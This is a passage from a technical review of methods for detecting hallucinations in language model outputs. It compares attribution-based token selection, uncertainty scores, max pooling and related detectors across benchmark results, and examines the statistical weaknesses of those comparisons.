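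With Llama-2-7B, DeepLIFT leads log-probability by 5.3 points. Both selectors were tested on the same answers, so an unusually easy test set would raise both scores. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. If the two results were independent, it would be about 3.8 points, and the lead would not be very convincing. Averaging over three separate test sets would reduce the 2.7 points to 1.6, but the three sets here partly overlap because they all come from the same 817 questions. With the correlation of 0.5, the lead is therefore two to three times the standard error.

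The evidence from GSM8K is stronger because its test set has 1,000 answers. If half are false, each AUROC has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points. The smallest lead over log-probability on GSM8K is 3.9 points, more than twice the standard error of the difference between two independent results. Attribution therefore probably selected more useful tokens than uncertainty did in these four settings. The order among the attribution methods is much less certain because most gaps between DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient are smaller than 1.5 points.

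### The labels behind the attribution scores

The attribution selectors have more information than the others, so a real difference in AUROC does not by itself show that attribution is the better kind of score. They divide the output of a proxy trained on labelled answers (about 500 for TruthfulQA and 2,900 for GSM8K), while log-probability, entropy and semantic importance choose tokens without labels. The second stage is trained on labels in every version, so the detectors with attribution selectors use labels twice and the others use them once.

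A fairer test would also give labels to the uncertainty selector. For example, a small classifier could learn from labelled answers how to combine each token's log-probability, entropy and part of speech into a selection score. If this closed most of the gap to DeepLIFT, the labels would be the main reason for DeepLIFT's lead.

The Grad-CAM results suggest that labels are only part of the explanation, and that how a method traces the proxy's estimate back to tokens also matters. Grad-CAM used the same labels as DeepLIFT, but its average was 2.4 points lower and only 0.6 points above that of semantic importance. This evidence is limited because it is unclear how Wang and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to text.

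### The number of tokens and the missing random selector

The selectors may also have kept different, unreported numbers of tokens. If Wang and colleagues put negative log-probabilities through the same softmax as the attribution scores, each token's share would be proportional to $1/P$, where $P$ is its probability:

$$\frac{e^{-\log P_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\log P_j}} = \frac{1/P_i}{\sum_j 1/P_j}$$

Suppose 12 of an answer's 13 tokens have a probability of 0.9. Top-p keeps nine tokens if the remaining token has a probability of 0.10, but only two if it has a probability of 0.02. Using DeepLIFT scores could select a quite different number of tokens from the same answer, so part of the gap in AUROC might come from how many tokens the second stage received rather than which ones.

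The number of selected tokens could reveal the proxy's estimate to the second network. DeepLIFT divides the difference between the proxy's estimates for the answer and for padding among the tokens. With an estimate of 0.70 for padding, that difference is 0.65 for an answer rated 0.05, but only 0.25 for one rated 0.95. Larger contributions tend to make the softmax sharper, so Top-p would keep fewer tokens from answers that the proxy rates as false. The second network could then learn to treat a short selection as a sign of error, whatever the selected words are. Nobody has shown that this happens in LAFaCT, but keeping a fixed share of tokens from every answer would rule it out.

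The comparison also has no baseline that selects tokens at random. Dropping tokens at random shortens the sequence, which could help or harm a recurrent network with only about 500 training answers. If random tokens gave an AUROC of 83%, the uncertainty scores would be no better than chance at finding useful tokens, but if they gave 79%, the uncertainty scores would be useful, though still worse than attribution.

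### The proxy on its own

Wang and colleagues tested whether the proxy alone could detect errors as well as LAFaCT, which would make the second stage unnecessary. They tried four proxies on Llama-2-7B. Two used only the last token, one with a logistic regression and one with a small neural network. The other two used all the tokens, one with a small neural network and one with a recurrent network. All four scored well below LAFaCT on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

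Adding the second stage therefore improves on the proxy's estimate. Some of the improvement may come simply from combining two classifiers, since two networks that make different mistakes often do better together than either alone. Averaging the proxy's estimate with the output of a second stage that reads every token would control for this.

Selecting the right tokens also doesn't guarantee the right verdict. In one GSM8K problem, three sodas cost \$1 each, each of two soups costs as much as the three sodas together, and a sandwich costs three times as much as one soup. The model multiplied the price of both soups by three, so it gave the sandwich's price as \$18 instead of \$9 and the total as \$27 instead of \$18. LAFaCT gave the calculations high scores but still accepted the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the many correct steps diluted the signal from the single wrong one,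 which is the problem selection was meant to solve.

### LAFaCT compared with other detectors

Across six models from 7 to 14 billion parameters, LAFaCT had the highest average AUROC on five question-answering datasets. MIND, which trains a classifier on the last token's hidden state and the average of all the final-layer states, came second every time, 2.1 to 3.2 points behind.

LAFaCT's lead was largest for long answers. With Llama-2-7B, it beat its strongest rival by 4.2 points on GSM8K and by 4.5 on MedQuad, a set of medical questions. Answers in both datasets average more than 100 tokens. The lead was 1.9 points on TruthfulQA and 1.1 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, where answers have only a few tokens, a detector called Factoscope was ahead by 0.1. One would expect this pattern if selecting tokens helps by removing filler, since short answers contain little of it.

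Much of LAFaCT's lead depends on selecting tokens with DeepLIFT. If it used log-probability instead, it would fall behind the strongest competing method in three of the four combinations of model and dataset in the selector comparison. Other parts of the design matter less, since replacing the loss function with either of two standard ones, or changing how the detector records token positions, lowered the AUROC by less than 0.9 points in every case.

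Wang and colleagues also compared LAFaCT with two detectors from 2025. SATMD measures how far each token's hidden states lie from a reference distribution, and LapEigvals analyses the model's attention patterns. Averaged over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and GSM8K, LAFaCT scored higher than the better of the two by 3.1 points with Llama-2-7B and 2.6 points with Qwen2.5-14B. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, however, LapEigvals scored 86.3% and LAFaCT 85.8%.

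The advantage almost disappears when the detector judges single sentences. Human annotators marked each sentence in the WikiBio dataset of GPT-3-written biographies as accurate or inaccurate. For this dataset, Wang and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how common errors are, so the scores are not comparable with AUROCs. With Llama-2-7B, LAFaCT scored 90.5% and MIND 89.9% at finding inaccurate sentences, while LAFaCT scored 62.9% and MIND 63.3% at finding accurate ones. Averaging all the tokens, as MIND does, may lose little when the text is one sentence long.

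On summaries of news articles, LAFaCT led by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The larger leads came from FRANK, which has only 500 summaries. A quarter of them, 125, were used for testing, and the standard error of a single AUROC at that size is about 4.5 points.

### How much labelled training contributes

The difference in AUROC between a trained detector and an untrained one is much larger than the difference between two token selectors. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, using log-probability instead of DeepLIFT to select tokens lowered LAFaCT's AUROC by 5.3 points. SAR, which uses no training labels, scored 26 points below LAFaCT. On GSM8K, the corresponding differences were 3.9 and 24 points.

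SAR uses neither hidden states nor labels, so the 26-point difference reflects the effect of both. Comparing two versions of HaloScope, a detector that reads the hidden state of the last token, gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of labels. The original version learns from unlabelled answers, and Wang and colleagues also trained one on labelled answers. With Llama-2-7B, training on labelled answers raised the detector's average over the five datasets from 73.7% to 82.9%.

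LAFaCT made a large gain with fairly few labels. With only 66 labelled TruthfulQA answers, it reached 83.2%, compared with 62.1% for SAR and 77.3% for the original HaloScope. With 362 labelled GSM8K answers, it reached 79.9%. The next best detector trained on the same small sets scored 81.8% on TruthfulQA and 76.4% on GSM8K.

### Detection on unseen datasets

Labels from one kind of question may not help with another. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained the detectors on four of the question-answering datasets and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each dataset. The AUROCs for Llama-2-7B, in per cent, were:

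| Detector | CoQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MedQuad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFaCT, trained on the same dataset | 89.11 | 85.76 | 88.23 | 87.07 | 81.51 | 86.34 |
| LAFaCT, trained on the other four | 74.92 | 71.19 | 75.26 | 70.06 | 76.88 | 73.66 |
| MIND, trained on the other four | 68.41 | 63.71 | 67.86 | 64.35 | 69.29 | 66.72 |
| SAR, no training | 69.55 | 80.58 | 62.06 | 63.13 | 72.31 | 69.53 |

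LAFaCT lost almost 13 points on average but stayed 4.1 points ahead of SAR. The other supervised detectors all fell below SAR. On TriviaQA, all four methods that need no labels beat LAFaCT, with SAR ahead by more than 9 points. Uncertainty scores therefore detected errors better in short factual answers of an unfamiliar kind.

Methods without training should have the same scores here as in the main results, whichever datasets the other detectors learned from, but four of their published scores differ. SAR has 63.31% on MedQuad in the main results and 72.31% in this test. If the lower figure is correct, SAR's average is 67.7% and LAFaCT's lead over it is 5.9 points. Two other methods also have higher scores on MedQuad in this test, and SelfCheckGPT has a lower one on CoQA. The digits after the decimal point match in all three MedQuad cases, which suggests copying errors.

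Wang and colleagues think that LAFaCT copes better than other trained detectors because its loss function arranges answers by similarity. They did not repeat the selector comparison on unseen datasets, where attribution's lead of four to five points might shrink or even reverse. The proxy may rely on patterns that hold only in its training data, whereas log-probability involves no training that could fail to transfer.

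### Exact answer tokens

Instead of using attribution or uncertainty to choose tokens, one can select the exact answer tokens, such as "Sydney". According to Luo and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal of error in these tokens.

This selection uses no gradients, token probabilities or true-or-false labels, though the classifier that then reads the hidden state is still trained on labels. The finding suggests that a detector can do well by locating the claim, without first identifying which tokens push a classifier towards predicting an error. Semantic importance similarly selects the words that carry the meaning, and it was the best label-free selector in LAFaCT.

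Exact answer tokens are difficult to find. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* points out that matching the reply against the correct answer requires already having that answer, and that using another language model to find the tokens adds computation. Exact answer tokens also work better for questions with one short answer than for biographies, which can contain dozens of separate claims.

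LAFaCT's comparison does not include exact answer tokens. Adding them would help explain why attribution succeeds. If they detected errors as well as the tokens DeepLIFT selects, DeepLIFT might only be locating the answer, and a method that doesn't use the proxy could replace it.

### The end of the first sentence

A much cheaper option is the rule from *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* that reads the end of the first sentence. It looks for the first full stop that doesn't belong to an abbreviation, an initial or a decimal number, and ignores everything after it. The researchers tested it on five question-answering datasets, with answers of up to 30 tokens. They also applied it to detectors that measure uncertainty over ten sampled answers, by cutting each sample after its first sentence. The average AUROCs, in per cent, were:

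| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, full reply | Llama-3.1-8B, first sentence | Mistral-7B, full reply | Mistral-7B, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on one hidden state | 72.5 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 86.9 |
| Predictive entropy | 58.2 | 76.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 53.1 | 74.9 | 65.6 | 65.8 |

For the classifier on Llama, the 15-point improvement is about three times the gap between DeepLIFT and the uncertainty selectors in LAFaCT. The improvement is this large because Llama often kept writing until it reached the length limit. When asked where in Missouri a radio station was, it named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated the claim until the text was cut off. The last token of such a reply is an arbitrary point in the repetition. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so the rule changed little for its classifier.

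The rule also improved the uncertainty scores, so its benefit is not specific to hidden states. Later text adds noise to any detector that includes it. In LAFaCT, rambling answers would most affect the versions that use all tokens or the last token. Part of DeepLIFT's lead over those versions could come from ignoring the end of the reply, which a rule based on full stops can do without labels or gradients. DeepLIFT's lead over log-probability is harder to explain this way, because repeated text is usually easy for the model to predict, so a method that selects uncertain tokens would mostly skip it.

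The first-sentence rule can miss a model's final answer or its error. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama began with "No." but then noted that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes. The rule covers only the "No." In a GSM8K answer, the first sentence is usually an early step of the calculation, and the error may come later.

### HaMI's learned selection

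HaMI, the detector from Niu and colleagues, uses labels to select tokens but needs no attribution. It scores every token, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and averages their scores to get the score of the answer. An extra term in the training objective keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens similar, because the state that reveals an error may be next to the wrong word rather than on it.

Niu and colleagues compared this selection with fixed token positions on TriviaQA and SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. Learned selection beat the last token by 0.7 to 3.0 points (1.8 on average) and the first token by 4.9 points on average. The answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so HaMI selected about two tokens from each and there was little filler to discard.

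These results come from a version of HaMI that also uses uncertainty. It multiplies each hidden state $h$ by a factor that depends on a measure $P$, with $\lambda$ set to 1:

$$h' = (1 + \lambda P)\,h$$

Niu and colleagues tried three choices of $P$: the token's own probability, a perplexity score for the whole answer, and the share of several sampled answers that agree with it in meaning. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

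| Measure used for $P$ | TriviaQA, Llama | SQuAD, Llama | TriviaQA, Mistral | SQuAD, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 78.3 | 88.3 | 81.3 |
| Token probability | 85.6 | 78.2 | 88.4 | 82.5 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 87.1 | 78.7 | 89.7 | 83.1 |
| Agreement among samples | 89.7 | 82.6 | 90.3 | 83.7 |

Token probabilities added almost nothing in three of the four cases. Agreement among samples added 2.0 to 4.3 points, but its factor is the same for every token in an answer, so it adds information about the answer as a whole and does little to distinguish one token from another. As in the LAFaCT results, uncertainty can help to judge an answer even where it is a poor guide to which tokens a detector should read.

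### Max pooling as an alternative to selection

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested HaMI against detectors that read every token. They gave all of them the same answers and labels. Their own detector converts each token's hidden state $h_i$ into 256 learned features. It then takes the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer and combines these values into one score $z$:

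$$u_i = \max(0,\, W^{\top} h_i), \qquad v_j = \max_i\, u_{ij}, \qquad z = w^{\top} v$$

This method is called max pooling. Suppose one feature responds to a place that doesn't fit the question and another to boasting. In the Sydney answer, the first might be 1 at "Sydney" and the second 0.8 at "largest", with each at 0 on every other token. Max pooling keeps the values 1 and 0.8, while averaging over the 13 tokens reduces them to 0.08 and 0.06. Each feature can take its value from a different token, so there is no need to choose which tokens to discard.

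Fujikawa and Sato also give a mathematical reason why averaging makes training harder. Suppose that only $s$ of an answer's $T$ tokens activate a feature and that the others leave it at exactly zero. The squared gradient of the answer's score, which governs how much one training step can improve that score, is then larger with max pooling than with averaging by a factor of at least

$$c\left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^2$$

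for some constant $c$. With one informative token, $(T/s)^2$ is 169 for an answer of 13 tokens and 16,900 for one of 130. Real features are rarely exactly zero on every other token, so these numbers describe an ideal case.

The experiments covered four sets of short-answer questions and LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers. The table gives, in per cent, the average AUROC over the four short-answer sets and the AUROC on LongFact with a limit of 1,024 tokens. SAPLMA is a classifier that reads the last token.

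| Detector | Short, Llama 8B | Short, Mistral 12B | Short, Llama 70B | Long, Llama 8B | Long, Mistral 12B | Long, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 81.8 | 86.4 | 89.0 | 74.2 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| HaMI without uncertainty | 82.5 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 78.3 |
| HaMI with agreement among samples | 87.7 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 71.4 | 78.4 |
| Average of all tokens | 84.7 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
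| Max pooling | 86.6 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 78.8 |

On short answers, max pooling beat HaMI without uncertainty in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and averaging all the tokens' features beat it in 11. HaMI beat SAPLMA in only seven combinations here, compared with all 12 that Niu and colleagues tested. Choosing two tokens from a short answer therefore gave little or no benefit over using them all.

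Using the whole answer mattered more on LongFact, where every detector in the table that uses more than the last token beat SAPLMA. Max pooling had the highest AUROC for all three models, though on the 70B model it was only half a point ahead of HaMI. These long-answer results are less certain because, at the 1,024-token limit, the training data contained only 69 false answers from Mistral and 35 from the 70B model, and because GPT-5 mini labelled the long answers from its own knowledge, without reference answers.

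Max pooling works well only after the network has learned which features to detect. When Fujikawa and Sato applied it directly to the hidden states, it did worse than averaging in nine of the 12 short-answer cases. Training on the labels therefore helps even though no step selects tokens, because the network learns which patterns to preserve, wherever they occur in the answer.

### Windows of neighbouring tokens

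Another way to avoid choosing single tokens is to judge several neighbouring tokens together. *What are Models Thinking about?* tested windows that slide along the answer, and flagged the whole answer if any window looked false. With Llama-2-7B, four-token windows were 85% accurate on news summaries and 87% on HaluEval, a hallucination dataset. Judging tokens one by one was 68% and 74% accurate, perhaps because a training label for the whole answer is wrong for most of its individual tokens.

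The advantage of windows may not carry over to other detectors. In the same experiment, the detector's accuracy with the last token was 53% and 51%, close to guessing, while classifiers that use the last token reach AUROCs above 80% in most of the other experiments. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but that does not explain so large a gap. The poor result probably reflects how this detector was built or trained.

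### Attribution or supervision

The success of max pooling makes it less likely that LAFaCT needs attribution itself. Both methods use labelled answers to learn which parts of a reply matter. LAFaCT trains a proxy and then attributes the proxy's estimate to tokens, while max pooling learns this in a single step. Once the labelled answers are available, training the detector takes two to four minutes on a single graphics processor.

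Some evidence still favors attribution. Within LAFaCT, selecting tokens with DeepLIFT beat reading all the tokens by 3.6 to 8.4 points, even though the second stage of the all-token version could also learn from labels which tokens to ignore. But that version used a recurrent network, which has to carry a sign of error across the whole sequence. Wang and colleagues tried several replacements for the recurrent network, including an average of the selected tokens and a transformer block, but not max pooling over the full answer. They also did not compare LAFaCT with HaMI.

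Scores from separate papers cannot fill this gap because AUROC depends heavily on how researchers label the answers. For CoQA, Wang and colleagues automatically scored each answer's agreement with the reference answer and counted it as factual if the score exceeded 0.3. Raising this threshold to 0.6 increased LAFaCT's AUROC from 89.1% to 92.5%, a larger change than its average lead over MIND. A direct test would train max pooling and LAFaCT on the same hidden states and labels. If max pooling matched LAFaCT on long answers, attribution would be unnecessary for detection, though it might still help show readers which words influenced the detector's prediction.

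## Attributing the model's own next-token predictions

LAFaCT and FaithSCAN attribute a classifier's output. Other detectors attribute the probability the language model gave each token it wrote, either to the earlier tokens or to parts of the model. For the Sydney answer, this takes 13 attributions, one per token.

A high score in this kind of attribution is not a sign of error. If "capital" has a high score, the word influenced the choice of "Sydney", but it should have influenced the choice of "Canberra" too. Researchers therefore look for patterns in the scores, such as whether a few words have most of the total. Attribution entropy measures how widely the scores spread. If $a_j$ is the share of earlier token $j$, it is

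$$H_{\text{attr}} = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

Suppose "What is the capital of Australia?" has seven tokens. If "capital" and "Australia" each have 45% of the attribution and the other five tokens have 2% each, the attribution entropy is 1.11. If all seven have equal shares, it is 1.95. Attribution entropy is different from the next-token entropy used in uncertainty-based selection.

Computing these scores takes no labels. Turning a pattern into a verdict usually does, because a classifier has to learn which patterns accompany errors.

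### Translations unrelated to their source

Translation is a natural place to test the idea because every part of a good translation should depend on the source sentence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) studied a Romanian–English model that sometimes ignored its source completely. For example, it translated a sentence about a journalist founding a periodical as a statement about a subparagraph of a European directive.

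They counted 567 translations with very low human ratings as hallucinated and 3,134 with very high ratings as correct. Integrated Gradients then divided each token's prediction among the source tokens and the English tokens already written. The average attribution entropies, with standard deviations, were:

| Scores over | Correct translations | Hallucinated translations |
|---|---|---|
| Source tokens | 3.51 ± 0.52 | 3.91 ± 0.50 |
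| English tokens already written | 1.73 ± 0.99 | 2.47 ± 1.15 |

If the values are normally distributed, source entropy alone would give an AUROC of about 71%. Sentence length could explain some of this. When the scores are spread evenly over a sentence, making the sentence 50% longer also raises the entropy by 0.4 (using natural logarithms). Tang and colleagues do not report sentence lengths.

They also trained a classifier to classify individual tokens as hallucinated or not, using these entropies and how much the scores changed from step to step. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.61. Flagging every token would give about 0.27 if the test data had the same mix of sentences and all sentences were equally long. The labels were crude because every token in a hallucinated translation counted as hallucinated.

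The classifier's false alarms often fell on the last piece of a word, on conjunctions and on common words such as "at" and "the". Tang and colleagues suggest that the model predicts such tokens mostly from the English it has already written. The same problem would affect names. The "jia" in "Ramos Mejia" would look safe by log-probability, while a classifier that associates errors with reliance on earlier output could flag it, whether or not the birthplace was correct.

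Tang and colleagues did not compare their classifier with log-probability or next-token entropy. They also trained the translation model further with an extra penalty for high source entropy. To reduce the computation this needed, they used Integrated Gradients with a single step, which is Input × Gradient with an explicit baseline. They then translated the English output back into Romanian and measured its overlap with the source using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. On hallucinated sentences, BLEU was 24.5 with the penalty and 10.7 after the same further training without it. But BLEU also rose from 35.3 to 44.9 on sentences the model had already translated well, so the penalty seems to have improved translation in general, not just on hallucinated sentences.

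### A direct comparison with next-token probabilities

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, tested whether the idea works for questions that a model answers from memory. They expected a model to rely on a few words of the question when it answers correctly and on many when it does not. When Falcon-40B correctly named Malta as the island where the town of Sliema lies, "town" and "island" had the highest attribution scores. When it wrongly named Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace as guardian of Scotland, the scores were spread over the question.

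They used two sizes each of the models OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon, from 6.7 to 40 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from three sets about capitals, founders and birthplaces, with 7,379 to 10,000 questions in each. For every model and dataset, they trained four classifiers on different information about the first generated token. One used Integrated Gradients scores for the question's tokens, and another used the full next-token probability distribution. The other two used attention scores and activations from the last layer. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were as follows, in per cent:

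| Information used | TriviaQA | Capitals | Founders | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients scores | 55.8 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| Next-token probabilities | 65.2 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 63.7 |
| Attention scores | 68.3 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Last-layer activations | 70.3 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 |

Next-token probabilities beat attribution in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. The attribution classifier used the individual scores rather than their entropy. The entropy was not a consistent sign of error either, since it was slightly higher for false answers on TriviaQA but lower on the other three datasets.

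Using the first token of each reply put attribution at a disadvantage. About 96% of the replies began with a line break, so the scores usually reflected what led the model to start a new line, not what led it to write "Malta". The probabilities and activations at that position can still contain information about the coming answer. But in preliminary experiments, Snyder and colleagues also tried the last token and a combination of all tokens, and found no meaningful improvement.

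Some of the attribution results are also suspiciously low. With OPT-6.7B, the AUROC on capitals was 34%. Random guessing on the 2,000 test answers would give about 50%, with a standard error of only about 1.3 points, so the classifier systematically ranked true answers as more suspect than false ones. Reversing its scores would give 66%, almost the same as the 67% for next-token probabilities. A backwards ranking should not happen when the training and test answers are random parts of one dataset, so an error in training or scoring may have hidden a real signal.

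### Layer-wise relevance propagation and the reasoning graph

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The answer should follow these documents, whereas a model answering from memory has no supplied text to follow. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find the passages that influenced each part of an answer.

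LRP passes the output value back through the network as relevance. If a unit computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and has relevance $R$, its input $x_i$ receives

$$R_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{z}\,R$$

For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a value of 4, and the unit has relevance 0.8, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.2, which still add up to 0.8. An activation function with one input passes its relevance on unchanged. Attention requires further rules, and Hu and colleagues use those of AttnLRP.

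The paper distinguishes substantive tokens, which carry the content of an answer, from linking tokens, which join that content together. In its examples, linking tokens depend mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while substantive tokens also depend on the documents. A hallucinated name or number carries content but, like a linking token, depends mostly on the earlier words in its sentence. In the Sydney answer, "Sydney" would therefore depend mostly on "The capital of Australia is", even though a supplied document named Canberra.

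To detect this, Hu and colleagues split the documents into sentences and the answer into lines. For each line of the answer, they average the LRP scores of its content words, such as nouns, verbs and names. A source sentence's link to that line is as strong as the sentence's highest-scoring token. This produces a graph that links each line of the answer to the document sentences and earlier lines that influenced it most.

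A small language model, already trained to classify whether two texts agree, then compares each line with the text linked to it. The detector flags the answer if the share of lines classified as hallucinated exceeds a threshold. Attribution is therefore used only to select the passages for this comparison. An ordinary text search might select them just as well, but Hu and colleagues do not test this.

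Their comparison has no detector based on log-probability or next-token entropy. The closest is SEP, which uses hidden states to predict semantic entropy without generating several answers. LRP4RAG is an earlier detector that combines LRP scores over the whole answer. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Detector | RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B | Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B |
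|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 66.3 | 71.6 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| LRP4RAG | 73.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Reasoning graph | 76.6 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 89.7 |

The comparison on RAGTruth may not be fair. Hu and colleagues copied some of the other detectors' results from an earlier paper, and several of these measure how well a detector finds hallucinated answers. For example, one detector's recall of 56.64% on Llama-2-13B is exactly 226 of the 399 hallucinated answers. The reasoning graph's scores seem to measure how well it finds correct answers, which were more common in that set. A detector that called every answer correct would get an F1 of 75% for finding correct answers, while one that called every answer hallucinated would get only 57% for finding hallucinated ones. The graph's lead of 6 points over LRP4RAG could therefore come from this difference in how F1 was calculated.

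### Seven sources of a token's probability

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, also study RAG, but they divide each token's probability among seven sources instead of individual words. Their method uses the fact that each part of a transformer layer adds its result to a running hidden state. After each addition, TPA calculates the probability that the written token $y$ would have if the model stopped there:

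$$\Phi(h, y) = \mathrm{softmax}(h W_U)_y$$

Here $h$ is the running state, and the weights $W_U$ turn a state into a score for each vocabulary entry. A component's contribution is the value of $\Phi$ after the component minus the value before it. The intermediate values cancel when the contributions are added, so the total is exactly the token's final probability.

TPA then splits the contribution of attention among four groups of tokens. It first divides each layer's contribution among the attention heads, which are units that each compute their own attention weights, and then uses those weights to divide it among the groups. With invented numbers, the 0.85 for "Sydney" might break down like this:

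| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting embedding | 0.00 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0.45 |
| Final normalisation | 0.10 |
| Attention to the question | 0.10 |
| Attention to the retrieved documents | 0.05 |
| Attention to earlier words of the answer | 0.12 |
| Attention to the current position | 0.03 |

The feed-forward networks are the small networks that follow attention in each layer. Earlier work associates them with knowledge stored in the model, so if they receive a large share of the attribution and the documents receive a small one, it might mean that the model did not use the documents. But the same breakdown would be harmless for the token "the".

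Lu and colleagues therefore average the contributions separately for each of 18 parts of speech, which gives 126 numbers per answer, and train a set of decision trees on them. This raised F1 on RAGTruth by 1.8 to 4.6 points compared with averaging over all tokens. A small contribution from the documents to nouns often indicated an error. Other patterns depended on the model. For example, a large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals counted towards a hallucination in Llama-2-7B but against one in Llama-2-13B. Averaging discards the position of each token, so the detector cannot show which noun is wrong. One false name among 30 true ones would also barely change its input.

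TPA did better than the uncertainty scores on RAGTruth. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 50.9 | 50.9 | 62.4 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 59.1 | 59.1 | 70.2 |
| Focus | 62.3 | 78.9 | 63.8 |
| SAPLMA | 70.4 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
| NoVo | 76.1 | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| TPA | 78.7 | 86.8 | 82.1 |

The perplexity and entropy results are identical for the two Llama-2 models in AUROC, recall and F1, which suggests a copying error. Perplexity normally means the exponential of the average negative log-probability, but Lu and colleagues describe their perplexity baseline as a distance between embeddings, so it is unclear whether the baseline tested log-probability.

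TPA was trained on labelled answers, whereas these uncertainty scores need no labels. SAPLMA and NoVo are fairer comparisons because both use labelled examples and the model's internal states. TPA beat SAPLMA by 6.5 to 11.2 points. It beat NoVo by only 2.7 and 1.8 points on the Llama-2 models, and NoVo was slightly ahead on Llama-3-8B.

The seven contributions add up to the token probability, so the classifier could combine them to recover, for instance, the average probability of the nouns. To show that the division into sources helps, one would have to train the same classifier on only the average probability for each part of speech. Lu and colleagues instead removed one source at a time. This lowered F1 by up to 5.8 points, but removing a source also prevents the classifier from recovering the exact total.

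TPA took about 20 seconds per answer because limited memory forced Lu and colleagues to process the tokens one by one. Processing them together would be faster.

### A signal from a span of middle layers

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, attribute a token's log-probability to a group of neighbouring layers by switching off part of the model. They set the outputs of the feed-forward networks in seven consecutive layers to zero and measure how far the log-probability of a candidate token $v$ falls:

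$$\delta_t(v) = \log P(v \mid x_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{off}}(v \mid x_{<t})$$

If switching off these networks lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.85 to 0.01, $\delta$ is 4.44. If it lowers the probability of "the" from 0.30 to 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.18.

To choose the layers, they tested five overlapping spans on TriviaQA questions that each model could answer. Switching off layers 12 to 18 had the largest effect on the correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although the effect was less concentrated in Qwen. In Mistral-7B, layers 20 to 26 had the largest effect. In correct answers, $\delta$ was high for answer words, names and numbers but close to zero for function words such as "the".

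False tokens tended to have even higher values. Ryu and colleagues took false answers to TruthfulQA questions, had another language model mark the hallucinated passages, and compared the tokens inside and outside them. In all three models, very high values were more common inside the passages. Part of this difference may arise because hallucinated passages probably contain more names and numbers, which have high values even when they are true. Comparing false names with true names would separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of word type.

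Ryu and colleagues use $\delta$ to guide the model's choice of words in a decoding method called DESCAPE. A small network is trained to estimate $\delta$ from a hidden state, which avoids running the model a second time for each token. DESCAPE gives a small bonus to candidates with an estimate between 0.5 and 3, and a penalty to those above 3 that grows with the estimate. With $\delta = 4.44$, "Sydney" would lose $0.5 \times 1.44 = 0.72$ from its log-probability. Ryu and colleagues do not report an AUROC for $\delta$ or compare it with log-probability or entropy as a way of finding false tokens.

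True words can also receive the penalty. In one test, the average signal on factual tokens was 9.6, above the threshold of 3. This may do little harm if the competing false names receive similar penalties. When the correct token was already the model's first choice, it remained first in at least 97.9% of cases on TriviaQA and another set of short factual questions.

The nearest comparison with an uncertainty method is with END, which uses entropy across the model's layers to choose words. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, and the percentage of facts in generated biographies that were correct:

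| Decoding method | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, Mistral | TruthfulQA, Qwen | Biographies, Llama | Biographies, Mistral | Biographies, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| END | 44.9 | 43.1 | 42.1 | 37.2 | 21.6 | 38.3 |
| DESCAPE | 48.5 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

DESCAPE beat END in all six cases, but on TruthfulQA its lead was only 0.3 points with Mistral and 0.1 with Qwen. The large gain in biographies appeared only with Llama. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative with DESCAPE, but the share that were truthful fell from 62.9% with greedy decoding to 62.0%.

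## Whether attribution scores reflect what the model computes

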